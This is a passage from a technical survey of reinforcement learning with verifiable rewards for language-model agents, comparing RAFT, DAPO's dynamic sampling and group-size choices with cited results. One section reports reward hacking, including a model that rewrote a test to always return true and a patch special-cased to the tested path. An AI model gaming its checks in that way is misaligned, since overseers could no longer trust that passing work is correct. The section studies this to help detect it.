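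*EntroPIC* (2025) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards and an average advantage of zero, training only on positive samples lowers entropy and training only on negative samples raises it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same pattern in experiments, and also found that responses grew steadily shorter under positive-only training. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the drop in entropy more narrowly to training on tokens the model has already mastered. When training skipped the tokens in successful responses that already had a probability above 99%, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested. If this holds more widely, developers could keep RAFT's simplicity and lose less variety in the model's responses.

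The narrowing matters most for hard tasks, where RAFT needs repeated attempts to find its next successes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training only on successes improved pass@1 but gave weaker pass@k as k grew, so the model gained less from repeated attempts.

Including failures slows this process but may not stop it. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a toy model in which reasoning is a path through a tree and some correct paths are much rarer than others. They proved that RAFT, Reinforce, PPO and GRPO, all without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of the rare correct paths towards zero. The common paths solve more of the problems, so they are reinforced more. Rejecting easy problems or adding a KL penalty helped to preserve the rare paths. Because the model is very simple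 and the proof assumes exact gradients, the result shows a tendency but can't be used to predict how fast a real agent would lose its rare solutions.

### RAFT on agent tasks

RAFT has done worse on long agent tasks than on mathematics. Shi and colleagues tested it against GRPO with groups of 8 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that take many steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RAFT reached an average reward of 0.110 and GRPO 0.366. With the 7-billion version, the scores were 0.201 and 0.378. With the newer Qwen3-4B, they were nearly equal, at 0.350 and 0.368.

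Shi and colleagues attribute RAFT's weak results with the smallest model to the scarcity of successful samples. This can't be the full explanation if rewards are pass-or-fail, because GRPO, like RAFT, learns nothing from a group of eight failures. GRPO gets its extra information from groups with mixed results, where it also learns from the failures and gives a lone success more weight than RAFT does.

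On ALFWorld, where GRPO's training had been unstable, RAFT scored 0.826 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.720 for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly ahead again. Training only on successes avoids any instability that comes from suppressing failures, so RAFT can be the safer choice when the model succeeds fairly often.

### When the checker passes a failure

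RAFT trains on whatever the checker accepts, so every wrong solution that passes becomes an example to imitate. Suppose the checker accepts all genuine successes but also wrongly passes a share f of the failures. Out of all rollouts, a fraction p are genuine successes and a fraction (1−p)f are false passes. The genuine share of the kept data is therefore

p / (p + (1−p)f)

| Success rate p | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
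|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 84% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 9% | 2% |

A checker that wrongly passes 1% of failures does little harm on a task the model solves half the time. On a task with a success rate of 1%, about half of the kept trajectories are wrong, and at 0.1% about nine in ten are. More sampling doesn't reduce these proportions. Balancing the data across tasks increases the overall contamination, because it gives more weight to the hard tasks, where kept trajectories are most likely to be wrong.

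Checkers also reject some correct solutions, which means more samples are needed for each success but doesn't add wrong solutions to the training data. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that rules for matching mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, whereas tests of program code, which software agents usually learn from, more often accept wrong ones.

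*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often wrong patches pass the tests in published training data. A dataset from the SWE-smith project contains 5,016 software-repair trajectories, all kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% of them behaved differently from it on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, and a language-model review judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One wrong patch contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked. The same method gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another public dataset, and Rajan found 2.3% in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. No human checked these labels, and a second model marked more of the SWE-smith patches as wrong.

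The harm depends on the kind of error. If false passes occur at random, they mostly cancel out over many samples from the current model, for the same reason that a constant added to every reward does. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained under such noise improves as long as the checker passes correct solutions more often than wrong ones, and gets worse if the reverse is true. By this theory, training could still work when half of the kept successes are false, though slowly and noisily. But a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out. False passes also don't cancel when the trajectories come from another model, as in *Marathoner*.

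Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such repeated errors with GRPO. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 250 short Python exercises. One copy was scored with the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other with a larger set of about 105 per exercise. Of the rollouts rewarded under the original tests, 8.8% failed the larger set, and about half of these were genuinely wrong programs. In 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false. Even so, the two copies finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other on new problems, and false passes did not become more common over 400 steps. This is reassuring for small models on short exercises, but an agent with 50 turns and access to the files has many more ways to pass a test without solving the task.

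*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly filtering can fail when the model can edit the tests. OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 attempts at an arithmetic puzzle in which it could change both the solution file and the test file. When it could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for example by making the test always return true. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 attempts that passed, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. They fine-tuned other models on this data and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. At the peak, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90% of their attempts, although neither had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The effect depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

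Developers can detect some of this contamination before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong code. They were least reliable on the hardest exercises, where only one to four of the 16 samples passed. On such tasks, developers may have to inspect each apparent success, which is usually practical because there are so few.

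## Sampling until the batch is full: DAPO

DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) is GRPO with four changes. Only one of them, dynamic sampling, deals with missing signal. It discards groups in which every rollout had the same outcome and draws new tasks to replace them. Unlike RAFT, which discards every failed rollout, DAPO keeps failures that share a group with a success.

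### The sampling loop

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks at random from the training set.
2. Sample n rollouts of each task from the current model and score them.
3. Drop every group in which all n rollouts succeeded or all n failed.
4. Add the remaining groups to a buffer, including their failures.
5. If the buffer holds too few groups for an update, go back to step 1 and draw more tasks.
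6. Once the buffer is full, compute advantages as in GRPO and update the model.

*DAPO* used full batches of 512 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts, and split each batch into 16 successive updates. A dropped task gets no further attempts at that point, but it stays in the training set and can come up again later.

The filter depends only on whether answers are correct. DAPO also penalises overlong answers, so 16 wrong answers of different lengths can have different total scores. A filter based on the total score would keep such a group, even though it contains no correct answer.

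verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for running DAPO in the open-source library it was built on, gives a typical configuration. The program draws 1,536 tasks at a time to fill a batch of 512. If a third of the groups are informative, one round is enough. If more than a third are, the program cuts the surplus, even though those groups carry a signal too. If the batch is still short after ten rounds, the program stops with an error and a message to check the data. Ten rounds make 15,360 groups, so the error appears when fewer than about 3.3% of groups are informative. With 16 rollouts per group, a training set in which every task had a success rate of 0.2% would be right around that limit.

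NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes the same loop in another library, which logs how many rounds each step takes and how many informative rollouts it discards as surplus. NVIDIA recommends drawing more tasks per round if the number of rounds stays high, and fewer if the number of discarded rollouts stays high.

DAPO mainly addresses tasks that have become too easy. As the model improved, it answered a growing share of problems correctly in all 16 attempts, so fewer groups in each batch produced a gradient and the updates became noisier. Refilling the batch keeps the number of useful groups constant, but it helps much less with finding rare successes.

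The other three changes are simpler. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. A later section covers how this works on hard problems. DAPO also averages the loss over all tokens instead of averaging within each rollout first, so long rollouts have more influence. Finally, it adds a penalty for long answers that grows as an answer's length goes from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens.

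### From 30 to 50 on AIME 2024

In March 2025, *DAPO* reported results for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a competition exam for US high-school students with 30 problems. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at the exam:

| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
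| + loss averaged over all tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain in the table, 8 points. However, each row adds one change to all those above it, and dynamic sampling was added last, so it might have added more or less to plain GRPO. On an exam with 30 problems, 8 points is only 2.4 problems.

Dynamic sampling had a smaller effect in later runs. The verl documentation lists a run of full DAPO that reached 52% and a run without dynamic sampling that reached 50%, both on the same hardware and software. A third run, without dynamic sampling or the change to the loss, reached 44%, though on different hardware and older software. In these runs dynamic sampling adds 2 points and the loss change about 6, roughly the reverse of the original table. According to the documentation, most of the original experiments, including the best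 one, also did not use the first change in the table, so the rows don't exactly trace the steps to the final recipe. With so few runs, the gain from dynamic sampling on this model could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points.

*DAPO* also reports beating DeepSeek's earlier result of 47% with the same base model in half as many training steps. These steps are gradient updates, so the count excludes the rollouts that the filter discards. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns about this way of reporting and notes that the number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of the number of updates, for example five times as many. If each update needs twice as many rollouts, halving the number of updates saves no sampling.

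The score is now out of date, because leading models were solving nearly all AIME problems by the end of 2025 and have since been applied to open research problems in mathematics. The table is still useful for comparing recipes on one base model.

### What a full batch costs

The expected number of groups drawn for each group kept is 1 divided by the average signal coverage of the tasks. If half of the groups are informative on average, the loop draws two for each one it keeps.

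*AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of rollouts needed for a single hard task as n divided by the task's coverage. When successes are rare, this is close to 1/p for any group size, the same number of rollouts that RAFT needs per success.

This extra sampling is harder to notice when the training set mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose n is 16 and the success rate is 0.5 on half of the tasks and 0.001 on the rest. Coverage is almost 100% for the easier half and 1.6% for the harder half, so the average is about 51% and sampling roughly doubles. To fill a batch of 512, the loop draws about 1,008 groups, half of each kind, and keeps about 504 from the easier tasks and 8 from the hard ones. The hard tasks therefore use half of the rollouts but supply 1.6% of the batch. Their share of the total advantage is about 0.8%, because a group with one success in 16 has about half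 the total advantage of an evenly split group.

GRPO would have found the same eight groups, on average, if it had sampled the same 1,008 tasks. Dynamic sampling is in effect GRPO with a batch that grows until it contains 512 informative groups. This makes the updates steadier, but it doesn't make a rollout more likely to succeed on any task.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes a different rule, in which the model keeps attempting the same task until it has at least one success and one failure. The expected number of attempts is 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. In the example above, hard tasks would make up half of the batch under this rule, and the batch would average about 500 rollouts per task. DAPO needs only about 32 rollouts per kept group because it discards a task if 16 attempts don't produce both outcomes, then draws another.

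### The drift towards middling difficulty

The filter changes which tasks the model learns from. If a training set contains equal numbers of tasks at five success rates, the kept batch looks like this:

| Success rate p | Share of tasks drawn | Share of batch, n = 8 | Share of batch, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 59% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 20% | 26% |
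| 0.999 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Tasks that the model solves about half the time dominate the batch, especially when groups are small. Plain GRPO learns from the same mix, since its uninformative groups have no effect. But in GRPO, the lack of signal from hard tasks shows up as a drop in the number of useful groups. DAPO always fills the batch, so a developer who monitors only the kept groups could miss that the hardest tasks have almost disappeared from training.

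Li and colleagues found this pattern with Sudoku puzzles shown as images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, with the same rollout budget for each method:

| Puzzle size | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 76% | 90% |
| 6×6 | 48% | 64% |
| 9×9 | 4% | 9% |
| All puzzles | 43% | 54% |

DAPO was clearly better overall with an equal rollout budget, which is good evidence for it, although its scores come from a single training run. Most of the gain came from the smaller puzzles, and neither method solved any of the harder half of the 9×9 puzzles. When training reached the 9×9 puzzles, 99.7% of DAPO's groups carried no signal about correctness. At that rate, the loop draws about 330 groups of 8, or 2,700 rollouts, for each group it keeps, and the example configuration in verl would have stopped with an error.

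### Measured rollouts

Few papers report how many rollouts dynamic sampling uses. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) counts all of them for Qwen3-1.7B trained on competition mathematics. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34% of the problems and succeeded in all eight on 17%. With a target batch of 8 problems and 8 rollouts each, DAPO dropped about half of its groups and generated 137 rollouts per step, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling. This is close to the doubling the formula predicts.

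After 250 steps, the model trained with DAPO solved 42.5% of held-out problems and the one trained with ordinary sampling solved 40.2%, up from 37.5% before training. But DAPO used twice as many rollouts. When Koyluoglu used 128 rollouts per step for ordinary sampling, the best result was 41.6%, with 4 problems per step and 32 rollouts each. With roughly equal numbers of rollouts, DAPO's lead shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.9. The remaining lead is small but may be real, because Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged two runs.

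A method that predicts which problems will be informative before sampling them reached 42.3% with only 64 rollouts per step (see the section on choosing tasks). Across ten ways of dividing the rollouts between problems and attempts, the share of uninformative groups the method removed did not correlate with its gain in accuracy. Removing these groups saves compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns more from their replacements.

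DAPO can also need more than twice as many rollouts as the update uses. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes two mathematics runs that applied DAPO's filter without refilling the batch. Each step generated 1,152 rollouts in groups of four. At the last logged step, the filter kept 432 of them in one run and 240 in the other. At those rates, refilling the batch would have taken about 2.7 and 4.8 times as many rollouts as the update needed. The small group size explains part of the waste.

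### Whether the extra rollouts slow training

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training. In a synchronous system, the update waits for every rollout to finish, so a few very long rollouts usually determine how long a step takes. Suppose most rollouts finish in two minutes and the longest takes ten. If the machines can run three times as many rollouts in parallel, the step still takes about ten minutes. In the original experiments, total training time changed little, and the model reached the same accuracy in fewer updates.

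This works if the extra rollouts run on machines that would otherwise sit idle. If the machines are already busy, three times as many rollouts can take nearly three times as long. It also depends on filling the batch in one round. A second round starts only after the first finishes, and it has its own slow rollouts, so two rounds in the example take about twenty minutes. Drawing 1,536 tasks at once, as in verl's example, makes a second round less likely but produces more surplus. Asynchronous systems, which a later section covers, don't wait for the slowest rollouts, so they have less idle time for the extra sampling to fill.

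Even when the extra rollouts add no clock time, they use electricity and, on rented services, often cost money per token. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly objects that the system must run complete, slow rollouts for the enlarged set before it can discard any of them.

Extra sampling is probably a bigger problem for agent tasks than for mathematics. Failed agents often continue until they reach the step limit, as in about half of the failures on iOSWorld. The all-fail groups that DAPO discards may therefore contain many of the slowest rollouts, and if so, those discarded rollouts determine how long each training step takes. Each agent rollout also needs its own simulated apps or code repository, so running three times as many at once is harder than generating more text.

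Refilling also needs a large supply of tasks. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld runs, every batch contained all 90 training tasks, so dynamic sampling could only have repeated them. Late in training, when every attempt succeeded in almost every group, filling a batch would have taken many rounds of sampling.

### A negative result on Countdown

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no benefit from dynamic sampling. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle Verma also used, with groups of 8. Dynamic sampling raised the surrogate objective, the quantity the algorithm directly maximises during an update, but not accuracy. After about step 75, the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it, and each of its steps took over 25% longer.

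By itself, the higher objective is weak evidence of better learning, because the objective is an average over the batch and uninformative groups contribute zero to it. Replacing them with informative groups raises a positive average even if the model learns nothing more.

DAPO either drops a group completely or keeps all of it, as *RubricRL* (2025), a paper on image generation, describes. A kept group always contains at least one success. Lian is therefore wrong that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses to a prompt, so that the best of the wrong ones receives a positive advantage. The misunderstanding may come from the pseudocode in *DAPO*, where the filtering step uses the symbol for a single response.

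The strength of Lian's result depends on what the code did. If it dropped whole groups, the measurements are still valid and only the explanation is wrong. If it removed individual correct responses, the experiment tested a different and clearly worse method. In both cases, the experiment covers one small model on one puzzle and is weaker evidence than Koyluoglu's comparison, which tuned each method separately and counted every rollout.

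### Giving rare successes more weight

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling makes poor use of the rare successes it finds. They prove that, on a task with success rate p, the filter multiplies the average advantage of a success by 1/(1 − p^(n−1)) and that of a failure by 1/(1 − (1−p)^(n−1)). At p = 0.1 and n = 8, the factor is 1.00 for successes and 1.92 for failures. They conclude that on hard tasks the model mostly learns to avoid the failures it has seen and learns too little from the successes.

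The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. At p = 0.1, 48% of failures are in groups where the other seven rollouts also failed, and those failures have an advantage of zero. Dropping them raises the average penalty per failure but doesn't change any individual penalty. In a group with one success and seven failures, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38 with or without the filter, so the group's advantages still sum to zero.

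The remedy could still be good. The method, DA3PO, doubles the advantage of each success in groups where fewer than half of the rollouts succeeded. In the example, the success gets an advantage of +5.29 and the failures stay at −0.38, so the update reinforces the success more than it suppresses the failures. On hard tasks, this puts DA3PO between GRPO and RAFT.

Gan and colleagues trained two models on the problems from *DAPO*, with 16 rollouts per problem, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

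| Multiplier for rare successes | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DAPO) | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| 2 (DA3PO) | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

A gain of about 5 points is large for such a small change. Pass@k also rose by about 6 points on both models, so the extra weight on successes did not narrow the range of problems the models could solve. The smaller model lost more when the multiplier went from 2 to 2.5. Gan and colleagues suggest this is because it has fewer successes on hard problems, so overweighting each one does more harm.

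It is less clear that the gain comes from hard tasks. The smaller model improved by 7 points on MATH, the easiest of the benchmarks, but by only 4 to 5 points on the three AIME exams. Applying the multiplier to all successes, or only to those from easier tasks, would show whether difficulty matters, but Gan and colleagues tested neither. They also compared each run's best checkpoint and tracked progress during training on one of the seven benchmarks, so some of the difference may be luck.

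DA3PO can't help when all 16 rollouts fail, because there is no success to amplify. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, call DAPO's approach passive filtering and object that a model may never learn the difficult tasks that DAPO keeps dropping. Their alternative, covered in a later section, gives such tasks more attempts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) proposes sampling each task in stages and stopping at the first success. If every attempt fails, the method puts an earlier correct response to the same task into the group, provided the model has produced one.

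## More attempts per task

Raising the group size n makes a group more likely to contain a rare success, but a group of 32 uses four times as many rollouts as a group of 8. A fair comparison therefore gives both runs the same total number of rollouts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, call this total sampling compute, C:

C = problems per batch × group size × updates

At a fixed C, a run with larger groups has to make fewer updates or put fewer problems in each batch.

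Group size doesn't change the expected number of successes per rollout. At a success rate of 5%, 32 rollouts contain 1.6 successes on average, whether they form one group of 32 or four groups of 8. Splitting them into four groups gives a higher expected number of informative groups, 1.35 compared with 0.81 by the coverage formula. Any advantage of large groups for the same number of rollouts must come from how the update uses the successes.

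Part of it comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives a success more weight the rarer it is in its group. At p = 0.05, the positive advantages in one group of 32 add up to about 6.0 on average, and those in four groups of 8 to about 3.8. At p = 0.5, the totals are almost the same, at 15.7 and 14.8. Larger groups therefore shift the update towards hard tasks. Averaging over more rollouts also makes each update less noisy. The drawback is that all 32 rollouts come from the same version of the model. With four successive groups of 8, the model may improve between groups, so later rollouts can come from a better model.

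### The best group size grows with the budget

Cheng and colleagues studied this trade-off in three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by how often the model solved them in 16 attempts before training. The easy set has about 6,000 problems that the model solved in 30 to 60% of attempts, and the hard set has about 5,000 that it solved at most once.

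Cheng and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 2,048 and the number of problems per batch from 32 to 1,024. A batch could hold up to 65,536 rollouts on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set, so groups on the hard set could not exceed 512. They scaled the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts per batch. For each budget, they then looked for the group size with the highest average reward on 300 held-out problems of the same difficulty.

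Small groups improved fastest at first but levelled off sooner than larger ones, so the best group size n rose with the budget on both sets, up to a limit. On the easy set the limit was 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard set the limit was lower, and groups of 512 finished with a lower reward than smaller groups.

Smaller groups work better on harder problems because they allow more updates for the same rollout budget. A problem with a 3% success rate already gives an informative group 86% of the time at n = 64. Increasing n to 512 adds little signal on that problem and almost none on problems far beyond the model's reach, and it leaves an eighth as many updates. Cheng and colleagues explain the result by noting that large groups use many rollouts on problems the model never solves. They do, but the share of rollouts used on those problems is the same at every group size,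 because the sampler ignores difficulty.

The best group size also depends on the measure of success. Cheng and colleagues used best@4 (the same as pass@4), the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and worst@4, the share solved in all four. The group size that maximized best@4 was larger than the one that maximized worst@4 on the hard set, and smaller on the easy set. The trade-off was clearest on problems that the untrained model had failed 128 times in a row, where larger groups raised best@4 but lowered both worst@4 and the average reward, and worst@4 peaked at n = 64.

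Group size (n) mattered less on hard problems. Validation reward varied by 9.2% across values of n on the easy set but by only 3.1% on the hard set, where changing the number of problems per batch moved it by 2.2%. With 300 validation problems, differences of 2 or 3% are close to what chance could produce, so the results support the broad pattern better than any exact value of n. Larger groups also beat groups of 8 at high budgets with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, although on easy problems both models stopped improving or got worse at n = 128.

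*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a theorem that the best group size depends on the data and the model but not on the budget. In its experiments on the MATH problems, which tested group sizes from 4 to 128, the best size was 64 at most budgets but rose to 128 as the budget grew. The best size also grew with the budget in Cheng and colleagues' runs, where the dependence was stronger.

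Koyluoglu found a similar advantage for large groups on a smaller scale. With 128 rollouts per step and randomly chosen problems, accuracy rose from 40.9% with 32 problems and 4 attempts each to 41.6% with 4 problems and 32 attempts each. But 4 problems with 16 attempts each also reached 41.6%, with half the rollouts. The share of uninformative groups fell from 62% with 4 attempts per problem to 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. It fell slowly because most of these groups came from problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. When a selection method picked problems likely to be informative, 32 problems with 4 attempts each did best instead.

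### Interference between problems

A lack of signal can't explain why groups much larger than 8 did better on the easy set, because at a success rate of 30%, a group of 8 already provides a signal 94% of the time.

Theory for a single problem also favours small groups. Cheng and colleagues model the problem as a choice among fixed responses. After t updates, the gap to the best possible performance is at most about

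A/(n·t) + B/t

where A depends on sampling noise and B is much smaller. For a fixed number of rollouts, n·t, the first term stays the same and the second shrinks as t grows. The best plan would therefore be to make many updates with small groups.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between this theory and their results to interference. All problems share the model's parameters, so an update that makes the solution to one problem more likely can make the solution to another less likely. They argue that larger groups spread each update more evenly over the problems in the batch, so performance falls on fewer problems as it improves on others.

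As evidence, they compared groups of 8 and 128 after the same number of rollouts. On the easy set, the model trained with groups of 8 came to solve many problems nearly every time, but its success rate fell close to zero on some that it had solved in 30 to 60% of attempts before training. Success rates were more even across problems with groups of 128. On the hard set, training with groups of 128 left fewer problems unsolved, while the gains with groups of 8 were concentrated on a subset of problems.

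These results fit the interference account, but noise within each problem could produce the same pattern. With only eight rollouts per problem, an update may reinforce a poor solution that happened to work, so performance on that problem can fall without any influence from other problems. Training some of the lost problems on their own, still in groups of 8, would help separate the two explanations.

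Cheng and colleagues ruled out one other explanation for the benefit of larger groups, that they give a more accurate estimate of the average reward, which GRPO subtracts from each score. They generated 256 rollouts per problem, used all of them to compute the advantages, and then trained on a random 64. This worked about as well as ordinary groups of 64 and worse than training on all 256, so the benefit comes from training on the extra rollouts. They attribute it to broader exploration, but training on all 256 also averages the gradient over four times as many rollouts, so lower noise may account for part of the benefit.

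### Groups of 512 on a model that had stopped improving

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tested very large groups on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had plateaued after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They continued training in two ways on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, both with DAPO's dynamic sampling. One run kept the original groups of 16, with 512 problems per step, while the other used groups of 512, with 128 problems per step.

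| Continued training | Rollouts | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| n = 16, 535 steps | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| n = 512, 107 steps | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| n = 512, 191 steps | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The second and third rows use nearly the same number of rollouts, so comparing them holds C roughly constant. Groups of 512 scored 0.6 points higher on both mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on the puzzles, and took about a quarter less time.

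Two kinds of efficiency contributed. Dynamic sampling kept 62% of the rollouts with groups of 512 and 41% with groups of 16, so the large-group run trained on about 7.0 million rollouts and the small-group run on about 4.3 million. The processors also generated 72 rollouts per second with the large groups and 37 with the small ones. Generation was faster because many attempts at one problem share the same prompt, which the software can process once and reuse, and because a larger batch keeps the processors busier.

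Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for large groups. When training makes the sampled successes more likely, it can take probability away from correct answers that the group didn't include. Training on successes alone can eliminate a second valid method in a similar way. The chance that an answer with probability q is missing from a group of n is (1−q)^n, so larger groups miss fewer of the correct answers. In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, some correct tokens lost probability with small groups, and none did with very large ones. The analysis covers a single token and a single update. A 50-turn agent task has far too many correct trajectories for any group to include them all, so large groups could reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

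After about 140 hours of training per run, groups of 512 raised the average success rate across more than 10,000 test problems by only 0.33 percentage points over groups of 16. The difference is statistically significant across problems, but the test doesn't account for variation between training runs. The large-group run also had a higher learning rate, which alone could have helped a stalled model. On a few benchmarks neither run made steady progress, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for some harder problems. They didn't test group sizes between 16 and 512, so smaller groups may produce the same gain.

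### Choosing the group size from a pilot

All of these experiments use single-answer problems, mostly in mathematics. For long agent tasks, the best evidence on group size comes from Pu and colleagues, whose AppWorld runs have served as an example throughout. Their recipe, CANOPY, starts from a pilot in which the untrained model attempts the tasks, to estimate the success rate p of the hardest ones. The developer picks a target coverage τ, the desired chance that a group includes a success, and solves for n:

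n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate of the hardest tasks | τ = 50% | τ = 80% | τ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 32 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 161 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts, which is the number the rule gives for a 5% success rate and an 80% target chance of at least one success. They treat the result as a rough minimum to weigh against the hardware budget. If the budget doesn't allow that many attempts, the developer can still use the rule to identify tasks that will rarely produce a signal.

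A small pilot can badly misestimate the success rate of a hard task. One success in 20 attempts suggests a rate of 5% and a group of 32. But a task with a true rate of 1% has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and a group of 32 would be informative for it only 28% of the time. If every pilot attempt fails, the estimated rate is zero and the rule gives no finite group size. Averaging over all the hardest tasks gives a steadier estimate, but it doesn't show which tasks are much harder than the average.

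### CANOPY on AppWorld and software repair

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 90 steps of 2,880 rollouts each, with 32 per training task, for a total of 259,200 rollouts. They deliberately kept the rest of the recipe simple, with pass-or-fail rewards, one update per batch, a small KL penalty and, as in DAPO, a loss averaged over all tokens.

AppWorld has two test sets. Test-Normal has 168 tasks, and Test-Challenge has 417, some of which involve apps that don't appear in training. The table below shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four runs except in the last row.

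| Model and test budget | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 100 turns | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| Trained, 50 turns | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Trained, 100 turns | 83.2 | 66.1 |
| Trained, 100 turns, single leaderboard run | 86.9 | 67.6 |

The single run topped the public AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026. Pu and colleagues report a lead of almost 12 points on Test-Normal over the next-best trained model, which was trained from the same base with a method called ESAT. But this compares their single run with the ESAT model's average over eight runs, which was 75.2. The lead is 8 points when both scores are averages, which is still large for a recipe that used no example solutions and no partial credit.

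They then applied the same principles to software repair with Qwen3.5-9B, training on 5,639 tasks from repositories that don't appear in the test set. Because each rollout took more compute, they reduced the group size to 16. The share of SWE-bench Verified bugs solved rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with more turns at test time. The starting score was measured with the model's reasoning mode switched off and only a command shell for tools. Hou and colleagues measured 53% for the same model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may be ability the model already had under better conditions. They didn't try another group size on this task, so the result supports the recipe as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of n.

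### What the ablations support

Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld model six times, changing one setting each time to measure its effect. All scores are for Test-Normal with 50 turns.

| Variant | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5 | |
| Reward for the fraction of tests passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Each rollout weighted equally in the loss | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | −6.0 |
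| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | −17.4 |

Each variant had only one training run. Repeated test runs suggest an error of about 0.5 points from sampling at test time, but the variation between training runs is unknown and could be several times larger. The losses of 16 and 17 points are probably real. The ranking of the variants that lost 5 to 7 points could change in a second set of runs, and partial credit may have no effect.

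The run with groups of 8 also took 90 steps, so it used 64,800 rollouts, a quarter as many as the full recipe. The 16.4-point difference therefore reflects both larger groups and four times as much sampling. A fair test would train with groups of 8 for 360 steps. Pu and colleagues call this the most important open check on their central claim.

Extra sampling at equal steps usually helps much less on mathematics. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) gives the best scores of ordinary GRPO runs with small and large groups. Averaged over its seven benchmarks, they come to:

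| Model size | n = 16 | Larger groups | Gain | Extra rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43.1 | 45.9 (n = 128) | 2.7 | 8 times |
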